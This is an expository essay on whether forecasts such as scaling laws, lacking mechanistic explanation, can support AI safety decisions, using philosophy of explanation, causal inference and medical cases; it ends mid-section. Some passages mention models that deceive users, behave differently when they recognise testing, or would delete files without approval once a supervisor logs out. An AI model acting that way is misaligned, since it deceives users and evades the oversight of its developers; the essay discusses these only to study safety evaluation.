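# Whether predictive models without mechanistic explanation can ground AI safety decisions

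## Prediction, explanation and the decisions at stake

AI developers and governments have to decide how to handle advanced AI systems before anyone knows exactly what those systems can do. One way to decide is to forecast with a predictive model, which is a rule, formula or trained network that predicts one quantity from measured values of others. A typical one in this field predicts an AI system's test score from the amount of computation used to train it. Such a model contains no mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of the parts and causal steps inside a system that produce its behavior. Researchers disagree about whether its forecasts can support a safety decision, which here means a choice to train, release, restrict, secure, pause or regulate an AI system in view of possible harm.

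A developer whose next model finishes training in six months must choose today how strongly to secure it, because strong security takes months to build. The developer mainly needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers that the network learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the model turns out to be skilled at hacking and the developer has only ordinary defences, a thief gets a dangerous tool. If the developer builds strong security and the model turns out mediocre, the developer has spent money and research time on a danger that never came. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the same problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be misdirected and waiting for conclusive data may leave people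 exposed.

Real companies have faced choices close to this one, and two took precautions before they knew how dangerous a model would be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety framework, so OpenAI put its strictest controls on Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that in November Anthropic moved the start of its next training run to January, partly to gain time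 to protect its technology against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Suppose the developer in the example commissions a forecast (the figures are invented). It predicts that the finished model will solve about 62 of 100 hacking tasks, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 45 and 78. The developer's security staff think a serious thief would find a model worth stealing if it could solve 70. If the remaining 20% splits evenly above and below the range, there is a 10% chance of a result above 78 and a somewhat larger chance of one above 70. The developer can use this estimate to start comparing the cost of stronger security with the harm from a theft. It still doesn't know why the model would solve those tasks,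 how it would do on different ones, or what would change if the engineers removed hacking material from the training data.

The developer would learn other things from an account of the model's inner workings: whether the model finds software flaws by a general method or recalls published solutions, which parts of the network produce the skill, and whether disabling those parts would remove it. But nobody can supply that account today, because the finished network does not exist. The nearest substitute is to analyze the inner workings of last year's model and assume that the new one will work similarly.

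### Basic terms

A capability is what an AI system can do when competently prompted, equipped and tuned for the task. These conditions matter for security because a model that fails a hacking task on a bare prompt may pass it with better tools and several attempts, and a capable thief would provide both. Researchers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Benchmark scores are one kind of behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system outputs or does, without any reading of its internal states. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

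The inputs to a forecast are usually easier to measure than its target. Compute is the computing resource that goes into training or running a model, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Loss is the average error of a language model in predicting text, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a performance measure to compute, data, model size or loss. A common form is

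L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that extra compute does not lower, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. With α = 0.05, chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Getting from loss to a particular capability is harder. Some capabilities are "emergent", a word that Bengio and colleagues use for those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

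Fitting a curve to past results is easy, so an out-of-sample test checks a predictive model on cases that weren't used to fit it. For instance, a curve fitted to AI models from before 2025 can be tested against the scores of later ones. Calibration is the match between stated and observed frequencies, so about 80% of a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome. A calibrated forecast may still leave a lot uncertain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that argues for making the forecasting of AI behaviour its own research field, gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Forecasts of the coin can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives heads a 70% chance on every toss has the probability exactly right but still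 gets an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This error comes from chance, so knowing the frequencies better can't reduce it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is fitted or tested and those in which it is used. The developer in the example faces it twice. Its next model may be larger than any model used to fit the scaling curve, and may also be trained with a new method, so the forecast has to extrapolate beyond its data. Later, the AI system will move from test exercises to live computer networks.

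Interpretability research reads or alters a trained network's internal states to learn how it produces its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with a network's internals and also establishes cause and effect by intervention. An intervention changes a variable from outside rather than just observing its value. For example, researchers who notice that a pattern of internal activity accompanies hacking have only a correlation until they suppress the pattern and see the hacking stop, which is evidence of a cause.

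### Two black boxes

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The term is ambiguous in this debate because it may refer to the AI system whose capability someone wants to predict or to the forecasting model that makes the prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the AI system the "base" system, which performs a task such as driving a car or writing code, and the forecasting model the "alt" system, which estimates whether the result will be good.

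The paper illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all perform at 62.5% on average but fail in different places. System A does worse as roads get more winding. A logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns a measurement into a probability) with windingness as its only input predicts A's failures well. The same kind of curve works for B with fog as the input. Predicting C's and D's failures requires both variables, and E and F seem to need a more complex family of functions, if they follow a pattern at all. A passenger could check the forecast for A with a pocket calculator, without knowing how A steers.

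"Unpredictable" is therefore a statement about the means of prediction as well as about the AI system, and the paper builds this into its definition. In the simplest version, with i for the task, s for the AI system, u for the user and v for how well things turned out, the unpredictability Q is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here p̂ is a forecasting model that gives a probability for each possible outcome V, F is the family of forecasting models that are feasible to consider, and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Q is the lowest expected error that any model in F can achieve. System C has a high Q if F contains only one-variable curves and a low Q if F allows two variables, even though the car is the same.

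A scaling law is a simple curve with three fitted constants. A reviewer can recompute its output and see what it omits, such as any term for a new training method. It is transparent, but it explains no mechanism, because no part of the formula refers to a step of computation inside the network. A developer could also train a large neural network on thousands of past evaluation results and use it to predict where the next AI system will fail. Reviewers would then have little except its track record to go on. By examining the inside of this forecasting network, they might learn that it relies heavily on compute and hardly at all on model size, which would help them guess when its forecasts will become unreliable. They would still not learn how the AI system itself writes an attack on a bank.

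### Models that exist and models that do not

Before training, there are no learned weights to inspect. A forecaster has only the training plan (the amount of compute and text, and the size of the network) and the record of earlier models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "hypotheticality" for a forecasting model's ability to answer questions about systems that nobody has built. Its example is a company that wants to estimate the accuracy of its next language model before paying for the training run.

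Interpretability can help here only indirectly. Researchers can study a predecessor or, once training has begun, checkpoints of the new model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe work on learning dynamics that tries to anticipate emergent capabilities this way. Applying the findings to the finished model is itself a prediction, and sometimes a doubtful one, since they also note that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another. A developer who distrusts the scaling forecast therefore cannot replace it with an explanation of the new model. The developer can prepare for the worst case, postpone the training run, or rely on expert judgement, which is also a forecast, though a less explicit one.

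Six months later, the weights are on the developer's servers, and the question is now how this particular model will behave with users and tools that the tests did not cover. Behavioural and mechanistic methods can both help answer it, but they compete for the same staff and weeks before release. Behavioural methods are quick and need few resources, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, because they only require running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. Mechanistic work takes more computation and much more of researchers' time. If the developer keeps updating the model after release, both kinds of results describe an earlier version.

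*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal reason to think that behaviour alone may not be enough to predict an AI agent's decisions. It treats the agent as having an internal causal model of its surroundings, and shows that two such models can fit the same observations yet lead to different best decisions once someone intervenes. For example, a maintenance agent might always have asked before deleting a file, at a firm where a supervisor was always logged in. In one possible internal model, approval is what prevents damage. In another, unapproved deletion causes trouble only when a supervisor is there to notice. Both models fit the logs, but when the supervisor logs out, an agent with the first would still have a reason to ask, while an agent with the second would not. The paper still allows a weaker kind of forecast. If the agent is competent and its internal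 model agrees with the observed data, an analyst may be able to rule out certain decisions as provably worse for the agent than others. If the unsafe decisions are among those ruled out, the analyst has a real safety guarantee without having examined the network's internals.

### Two opposed answers

Supporters of behavioural prediction hold that a safety decision depends on what will happen, so a forecast with a good record is the right sort of evidence for it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and argues that whether someone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. The paper also argues that following every internal step would be impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people want AI systems to produce things that they could not have worked out themselves. A decision-maker can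 instead identify the conditions under which a system predictably works, use it only under those conditions, and refuse any use where the estimated probability of harm is too high. Anyone can also check forecasts against outcomes, whereas explanations are often tested less strictly. Barez and colleagues, who favour interpretability, report that researchers often validate its methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible. Supporters can add that a model that does not exist yet has no mechanism to examine.

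Supporters of mechanistic understanding reply that past good behaviour is a guide to the future only while whatever produced it keeps working in the same way, and that outputs do not reveal what produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may reach identical answers by very different means, one using a robust method and the other a shortcut that fails under distribution shift. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave accordingly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, draw on safety engineering to make the related argument that nobody can justify a decision to deploy an advanced system, or to hold it back, without sufficient understanding. They argue that the decision-maker must understand the system in its setting, the safety argument and the decision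 itself, not only the network's internals, and may use simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. Barez and colleagues see the greatest need to look inside a model when someone has to detect intentions that the outputs conceal, give a guarantee that holds beyond the tested conditions, or establish that the model lacks a dangerous capability, since a behavioural test can confirm only that a capability is present.

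## Which safety decisions need a cause and which need only a forecast

A developer can use a forecast to estimate how good its next model will be at hacking. To make the model worse at hacking, the developer has to know how a given action would change that ability, and the forecast may not include this. Philosophers and economists have argued over this difference for decades, mostly with examples from weather, medicine and markets.

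### Explanation and prediction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) distinguished description, which answers "what?", from explanation, which answers "why?". They treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and facts about the case, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the laws must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. In their opening example, the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly and then rises when someone plunges the thermometer into hot water. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands, leaving more room for the mercury, and the level drops. When the mercury warms up, it expands more than the glass did, and the level rises.

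Hempel and Oppenheim argued that scientific predictions have the same form as explanations. If a thermometer's mercury dips briefly when it is put in hot water, someone who deduces the dip from laws after seeing it has explained it, and someone who does so beforehand has predicted it. They called this difference "of a pragmatic character", and added that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless people who had it in time could have predicted the event from it. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" fails that test, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

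If this thesis were right, much of the dispute over AI forecasts would disappear, because anyone who deduced a new model's loss from its compute and a true general law would have both predicted and explained the loss. One could reply that a scaling law is only a curve fitted to past results and isn't really a law, but the thesis has a more serious problem.

When a barometer reading falls sharply, a storm usually follows, so a sailor can predict the storm from the reading. The reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Deductions from exact laws can also fail to explain. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, the laws of optics and geometry imply that the pole is 10 metres tall. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The Stanford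 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* classes such cases as counterexamples to the sufficiency of Hempel's conditions, since an argument can satisfy them and still fail to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* attributes this failure to the fact that Hempel's theory considers only logical form and doesn't mention a physical connection between an event and the facts that are supposed to explain it.

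Calendar-based AI forecasts predict a model's score from its release date, because later models tend to score higher. But the date does not cause the score, so delaying the release of a finished model by a year would not improve it.

In his 2003 account of explanation, the philosopher James Woodward handles these cases by asking what would change under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* give a rough condition in this spirit for simple cases, where no backup cause is waiting to take over. A cause explains an effect if both occurred, if the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and if the cause has some chance of bringing about the effect on other occasions. Holding the barometer's needle still does not prevent the storm, so the reading fails the test. Sawing the flagpole in half also halves the shadow, but changing the shadow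 with a lamp leaves the pole as it was. Woodward's test is whether the effect depends on the cause, and a person can know that it does without knowing the steps in between.

### Friedman's case for prediction

The economist Milton Friedman thought that critics wasted their time when they attacked a theory for its unrealistic assumptions. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that an assumption only has to be close enough to the truth for the purpose, and that the way to find out is to see whether the theory predicts well. His example is the law of falling bodies, which gives the distance s that an object falls in t seconds as

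s = ½ · g · t²

where g is about 32 feet per second per second. A ball dropped from a 64-foot roof should therefore land after two seconds. Physicists can derive the formula for a vacuum, while air at sea level presses on every square inch with about 15 pounds. Nobody can say whether 15 is close enough to zero until they drop something. It is close enough for a compact ball from a roof and nowhere near for a feather. The formula also goes wrong for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air up there is thinner. Friedman took the same view of an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion, although no player does.

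People who forecast AI capabilities can use this argument to say that a scaling law that predicts well doesn't have to describe the network. But Friedman counted the conditions under which a formula works, and the size of its errors, as part of the hypothesis. By that standard, a capability forecast is unfinished without an error range and a list of the conditions under which it holds. Friedman also recognised that any finite set of facts fits an infinite number of hypotheses. For example, a price that rises by exactly the amount of a new tax is consistent with both competition and monopoly, much as the maintenance agent's logs fitted two different internal models.

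Friedman mostly wanted predictions about the effects of actions. He thought that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage broadly agree on the aim of a living wage for all, but disagree about how many people the law would put out of work. Even an accurate forecast of next year's unemployment rate would not settle their argument. Friedman's essay therefore gives much more support to models with unrealistic assumptions than to models that leave out causes.

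Friedman also allowed that a mechanistic explanation could be better than a purely predictive one. As an illustration, he proposed that leaves grow as if each one were seeking the most sunlight, which correctly predicts that a tree has denser leaves on its south side. He still preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a wider theory that has survived more tests. Someone who favours interpretability can accept this standard, but an account of a network's internals would then have to yield correct predictions that behavioural evidence alone does not.

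### Three kinds of knowledge

These arguments involve three kinds of knowledge that people often confuse. Predictive knowledge is knowing that X predicts Y, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Causal knowledge is knowing that changing X changes Y. Mechanistic knowledge is knowing the parts and steps through which X changes Y.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use standard notation from statistics that keeps prediction and causation apart. Their subject is software that helps officials to decide about people, for example in courts, hospitals and job centres. A predictive model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the features X. For the effect of an action, they write Y(1) for the outcome if someone takes the action and Y(0) for the outcome if nobody does, so that

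average effect = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) ]

Nobody can observe the same case both with and without a treatment. A patient, for example, either takes the drug or doesn't. A randomised experiment gets around this by comparing groups that differ only by chance and by the treatment.

Suppose a developer trains ten small AI models, with hacking material removed from the training text of five chosen at random (the numbers are invented). On average, the filtered models solve 22 of 100 hacking tasks and the others solve 40, so the filter reduces the number solved by an estimated 18. This result tells the developer about the filter's causal effect, subject to the noise in such a small sample, but not about how the filter works. The filtered models may lack facts about software flaws, or they may know the facts but lack practice in using them. Doctors have long prescribed drugs on this kind of evidence. Critics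 of black-box evidence sometimes overlook that a decision-maker can have causal knowledge without knowing the mechanism.

AI developers can get closer than doctors to seeing both outcomes, because they can copy a half-trained model and continue training one copy with the filter and the other without it. They can rarely afford to do this with their largest model, so they have to forecast the filter's effect there by assuming that the −18 from small models carries over.

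Mechanistic knowledge would help here. An experimenter who has only seen hot water push up the mercury can't tell what a different thermometer would do. Hempel and Oppenheim's account implies that if the tube expanded more than the mercury, the level would fall and stay down. Similarly, a developer that knew the filter worked by removing facts could guess that it would fail for a model with access to web search. Mechanistic knowledge doesn't replace the experiment, though. Someone who knows only that glass and mercury both expand still needs to measure the two rates to predict which way the level will go.

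Without an experiment, the developer might compare models that other companies have already trained with and without a filter. Liu and colleagues list the assumptions behind this comparison. One is that the models don't differ in some unrecorded way that also affects the outcome. This is doubtful, since a company that filters its data probably takes other precautions too. Another is that models of each type exist at every relevant size. If every company filters the training data of its largest models, there is no data on large models trained without a filter.

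### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) asks which policy decisions need causal knowledge. In its example, someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

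Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome that matters, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the decision-maker knows for every combination of the two. The change in payoff from a small change in the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action when Y stays the same. Its size usually depends on Y, as the benefit of an umbrella depends on rain, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The product after it is the benefit from changing Y, and it includes the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀. An umbrella doesn't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the problem is purely one of prediction. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the causal problem remains.

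Most safety decisions are yes-or-no choices, for which the same split works without calculus. If Y₀ is the outcome without the action and Y₁ the outcome with it, then

π(1, Y₁) − π(0, Y₀) = [π(1, Y₀) − π(0, Y₀)] + [π(1, Y₁) − π(1, Y₀)]

Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers comfort by 2 points and getting soaked lowers it by 10. The bracket for the direct benefit is −2 − (−10) = 8 if it rains and −2 − 0 = −2 if it stays dry. The bracket for the benefit from changing Y is zero in both cases because an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so an accurate rain forecast provides all the missing information.

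A model that predicts an outcome well can be useless for estimating how each input affects it. Kleinberg and colleagues show why with a two-input formula. The data put one input's weight at 1, give or take 0.001, and the other's at 4, give or take 10. Using the weight of 4 in a forecast mostly adds noise, so it is better to shrink it towards zero, deliberately biasing the weight to reduce the total error. A network that forecasts AI capabilities might similarly give almost no weight to a training method, even though changing the method would alter those capabilities a great deal.

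Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacements, which about 500,000 Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, receive each year at roughly $15,000 per operation. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after surgery goes through the pain without getting the benefit. Among 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 1.4% died within a month and another 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers counted only the later deaths as signs of a futile operation, because the surgery itself may have caused some of the early ones. In those cases, the decision to operate would have changed the outcome they wanted to predict.

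They fitted a predictive model to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims before the operation, and tested it on the other 32,695. Among the 1% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in the one-to-twelve-month period. (The article's text gives 56%, but its table gives 43.5%, which fits its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations, since 0.01 × 0.435 / 0.042 ≈ 0.10.) The researchers then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible people with lower risk. This would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation averted.

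The forecast required knowledge about surgery, but no explanation of why anyone died. The researchers assumed that a new joint improves the rest of a patient's life, and they checked whether the patients at highest risk of death also needed surgery most. Signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. If they had, ranking patients by risk alone could have taken operations away from the people who would benefit most.

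### Is every decision causal?

A sceptic can object that there are no pure prediction problems, because people act to bring something about. Friedman himself wrote that any policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. Even an umbrella has the effect of keeping its owner dry.

The payoff function π already includes the umbrella's effect. People know what umbrellas do but not whether it will rain, and since an umbrella doesn't influence the rain, they have no causal question left to research. Whatever other effects an action has, the causal term matters only if the action affects the predicted variable.

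This answer is right but easy to abuse, because the decision-maker chooses which variable to call Y. Liu and colleagues contrast the umbrella decision with a physician's decision about whether to prescribe a drug. The physician could choose the current severity of the illness as Y, since the prescription cannot change it, and claim to have an umbrella problem. But then π would have to include the drug's benefit at each level of severity, which the physician doesn't know. According to Liu and colleagues, the two problems differ in how much causal understanding people build in from the start and how much they still have to learn from data. Before relying on a forecast alone, then, a decision-maker should check that the action does not change Y and that the payoff of each action is known for every plausible value of Y.

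The same forecast can be enough for one decision but not for another. American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Keeping the defendant in jail largely prevents both, so the score gives a judge most of the information needed to assess the benefit of detention, though not the harm to a person who is legally innocent. Some courts also use these scores to choose people for supervised release, which may involve an electronic tag or meetings with a counsellor. The effect of supervision is uncertain. Data from Cook County, Illinois, suggest that it reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, but the size of the reduction differed considerably between racial groups at similar levels of risk. Ranking defendants by risk therefore doesn't reliably identify those for whom supervision is most effective.

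With Y as a harm, the two ways to choose who gets a limited service are

choose by risk: E[ Y(0) | X ] > t
choose by effect: E[ Y(0) − Y(1) | X ] > t

where t is a cut-off that depends on the budget. The rules agree when the highest-risk cases also benefit most. An American programme that required some unemployed people to attend training chose those who were likely to draw benefits for longest. A study that Liu and colleagues discuss improved the forecasts of how long people would draw benefits and found that these forecasts were generally unrelated to how much the training helped. Officials might still prefer to serve the worst-off first, but they would have to defend this as a moral choice.

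Prediction is enough when an action works well for practically everyone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a large cash payment. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, the staff only need to find the right people. AI developers can likewise act on a forecast alone if they use a safeguard that works on almost any model, whatever is going on inside it. If the safeguard works on only some models, they also have to find out which kind they have.

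### Six AI decisions

The table applies the check to six decisions that AI developers and governments face.

| Decision | Variable to predict | Does the action change it? | What the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to have security ready | Hacking skill of the finished model | Hardly | A forecast |
| When to schedule tests | Date at which a model reaches a worrying skill | No, unless results feed into training | A forecast |
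| Whether to release | Harm to the public | Yes | The effect of release |
| Which training change reduces deception | How often the model deceives | Yes, by design | The effect of each change |
| Whether to pause training | Capability and safeguards at a later date | Yes | Forecasts with and without a pause |
| Where to set a legal threshold | Which models will be dangerous | Yes, if developers react | A forecast and the likely reaction |

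The developer that expects its next model to solve about 62 of 100 hacking tasks has an umbrella problem when it plans its security, because better security doesn't make the model worse at hacking. The developer does need to know that its security stops attackers, but it can test this by hiring people to attack its servers, without understanding the model's internals. Tighter security may also slightly delay the dangerous model, since Help Net Security reported that it delayed research at OpenAI. A forecast that ignores this delay is wrong in a harmless way, because the security would be ready early.

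Scheduling tests also needs only a forecast. Evaluators may need weeks to write new tasks and recruit experts, and a forecast of when a model will reach a certain skill level gives them a date to work towards. Testing a model doesn't improve it unless the developer trains on the results.

Even these forecasts depend on what people did in the past. Liu and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that courts derive from data older than a reform, and which overestimate risk because the reform has since reduced it. AI forecasts could easily underestimate risk instead. If the companies behind recent models had filtered hacking material out of their training data, a curve fitted to those models' hacking scores would reflect the filtering and underestimate a new model trained on unfiltered text. To avoid this error, the forecaster needs to know that the companies used a filter,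 but not how it works.

Release is much more like the physician's decision. The developer needs to compare the harm if it releases the model with the harm if it doesn't, since criminals who can't get this model may use another one. A predicted score of 62 tasks gives neither amount. Treating the decision as an umbrella problem because release doesn't change the model's skill would repeat the physician's mistake, since nobody knows how much harm a model with that score would do in public. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, argue that people who use predictions to allocate something typically need to estimate counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would happen under each available choice. Past releases are a poor source for such estimates, because companies tended to release models they already believed were safe enough. A developer could instead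 give early access to a random group of applicants and compare them with the rest. That would reveal common kinds of misuse, though probably not a rare catastrophe.

One important exception is a forecast low enough to settle the hacking part of a release decision. If a sound forecast puts a model's hacking skill near zero even with good tools and tuning, releasing the model can't add much harm through hacking, whatever the details of the payoff function. With a high forecast, the developer still has to look further.

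Choosing a training method to reduce deception requires causal knowledge, because a training change is useful only if it makes the model deceive less. Suppose a predictive model correctly forecasts that the next AI system will deceive users in 3% of test conversations. The developer then knows how common deception will be, but not which of four training changes would reduce it. It might notice that models from one company deceive less and copy that company's method, but the company may differ in ten other ways. The developer needs experiments in which it varies the method and keeps everything else the same. Such experiments can show that a method works without explaining how, as the filter experiment did. The serious difficulty is measurement, because a training change that makes deception harder to detect could lower the measured rate as much as one that makes the model honest. An account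 of what the training changed inside the network could distinguish these two cases.

A pause in training directly changes the variable being forecast. Most capability forecasts assume that training continues, so they estimate only Y(0), the outcome without a pause. Y(1), the outcome with a pause, is fairly easy to estimate for the developer's own model because the weights stop changing. In this respect a pause resembles pretrial detention. The pause's effect on safety in general is harder to estimate because it depends on whether staff use the time to finish their safeguards and whether competitors keep training. A more precise scaling law would improve the estimate of what the pause prevents, but not the estimate of what staff and competitors would do during it.

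A legislator setting a compute threshold for AI regulation needs some causal knowledge about companies as well as a forecast. Compute predicts capability, so the legislator can target the most capable models by imposing duties on every model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations. But this gives a developer just above the threshold a reason to train more efficiently and slip below it. If many do, models below the threshold will become more capable than the old data suggest, and the legislator will have weakened the relationship that justified the threshold. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Kleinberg and colleagues also point to it when they suggest studying how people change their behaviour once regulators or police change the algorithms that decide whom to monitor. The legislator therefore needs to know such things as what it costs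 companies to get under the threshold, but doesn't need to know how a neural network hacks.

### When a decision changes the forecast's record

Decisions that change the predicted variable also make it hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

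The usual check would not reveal the mistake. Medical researchers often grade such models by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, when everyone received treatment, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survived (again, the figures are invented). Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% in the slow group and drops to 30% in the fast group. The AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because the additional deaths in the fast group widen the difference in survival between the groups.

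A safety forecast can affect the evidence used to judge it. If a forecast says that a model will be poor at hacking, evaluators may test it for two days instead of three weeks, miss the prompts and tools that bring out its skill, and record a low score. The forecast then appears correct. Conversely, if a developer pauses training because of a forecast of danger, the dangerous model never appears, and critics may call the forecast a false alarm. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by setting the amount of testing before anyone sees the forecast. A developer that pauses training can at least record what it expects to happen with and without the pause, then check its prediction for the pause.

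van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result that sounds fatal to forecasting. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains well calibrated after doctors start to use it for treatment decisions, it was useless for those decisions, because it did not change the outcomes. The result concerns cases where the purpose of the decision is to change the predicted outcome. An umbrella has a different purpose. A rain forecast can be just as well calibrated after everyone has bought an umbrella as it was before, and it still keeps people dry. Likewise, a developer that secures its servers because of a capability forecast should expect the forecast to remain as accurate as it was, and can go on checking it against the scores of finished models.

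## What happened when medicine, weather services and governments relied on predictive models

Doctors, weather services and governments acted on predictions nobody could explain long before AI developers did. Some of those predictions have held up for decades and others failed within a few years, often for reasons that had little to do with whether anyone knew the mechanism.

### Drugs with no known mechanism

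Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London cites both drugs in defence of black-box diagnostic programs. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than why, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out and dispute his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

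A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the patient's diagnosis and history, and expects the drug to reduce episodes of mania and depression. Geddes, Burgess and colleagues (2004), in *Long-Term Lithium Therapy for Bipolar Disorder*, pooled five trials with 770 patients and found that about 40% relapsed on lithium, compared with 60% on a placebo. Because the trials were randomised, the 20-point difference estimates the drug's effect, so doctors know that lithium causes fewer relapses without knowing the mechanism.

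A forecast fitted to past records lacks this experimental support, because nobody intervened on anything to obtain the data. The two drugs are a good precedent for an AI safeguard that researchers have tested by experiment, whether or not they know why it works, but a poor one for a curve that relates compute to hacking skill. That curve needs to be supported by a record of correct predictions instead.

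London's argument is stronger as a warning about mechanistic theories. For decades, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the untested theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually found that less drastic operations worked as well.

Hatherley and two fellow philosophers accept that the comparison with drugs is a good reason not to ban opaque programs outright, but they think doctors may still have good reason to prefer transparent ones. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, and more often when they can't see how it works. In 2023 the philosophers found little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had improved patients' health. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin,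 who denies that transparent models have to be less accurate.

A transparent program that doctors follow could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore. Testing this would require another trial, in which some hospitals use the program and others don't. The trial would measure the program's effect on patients, as trials of lithium do, whereas most evaluations only measure how often the program is right.

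### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known mistake in medical machine learning came from patient records that were not collected in a trial. In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyses one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and has 46 features for each patient, such as age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

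The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A third method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

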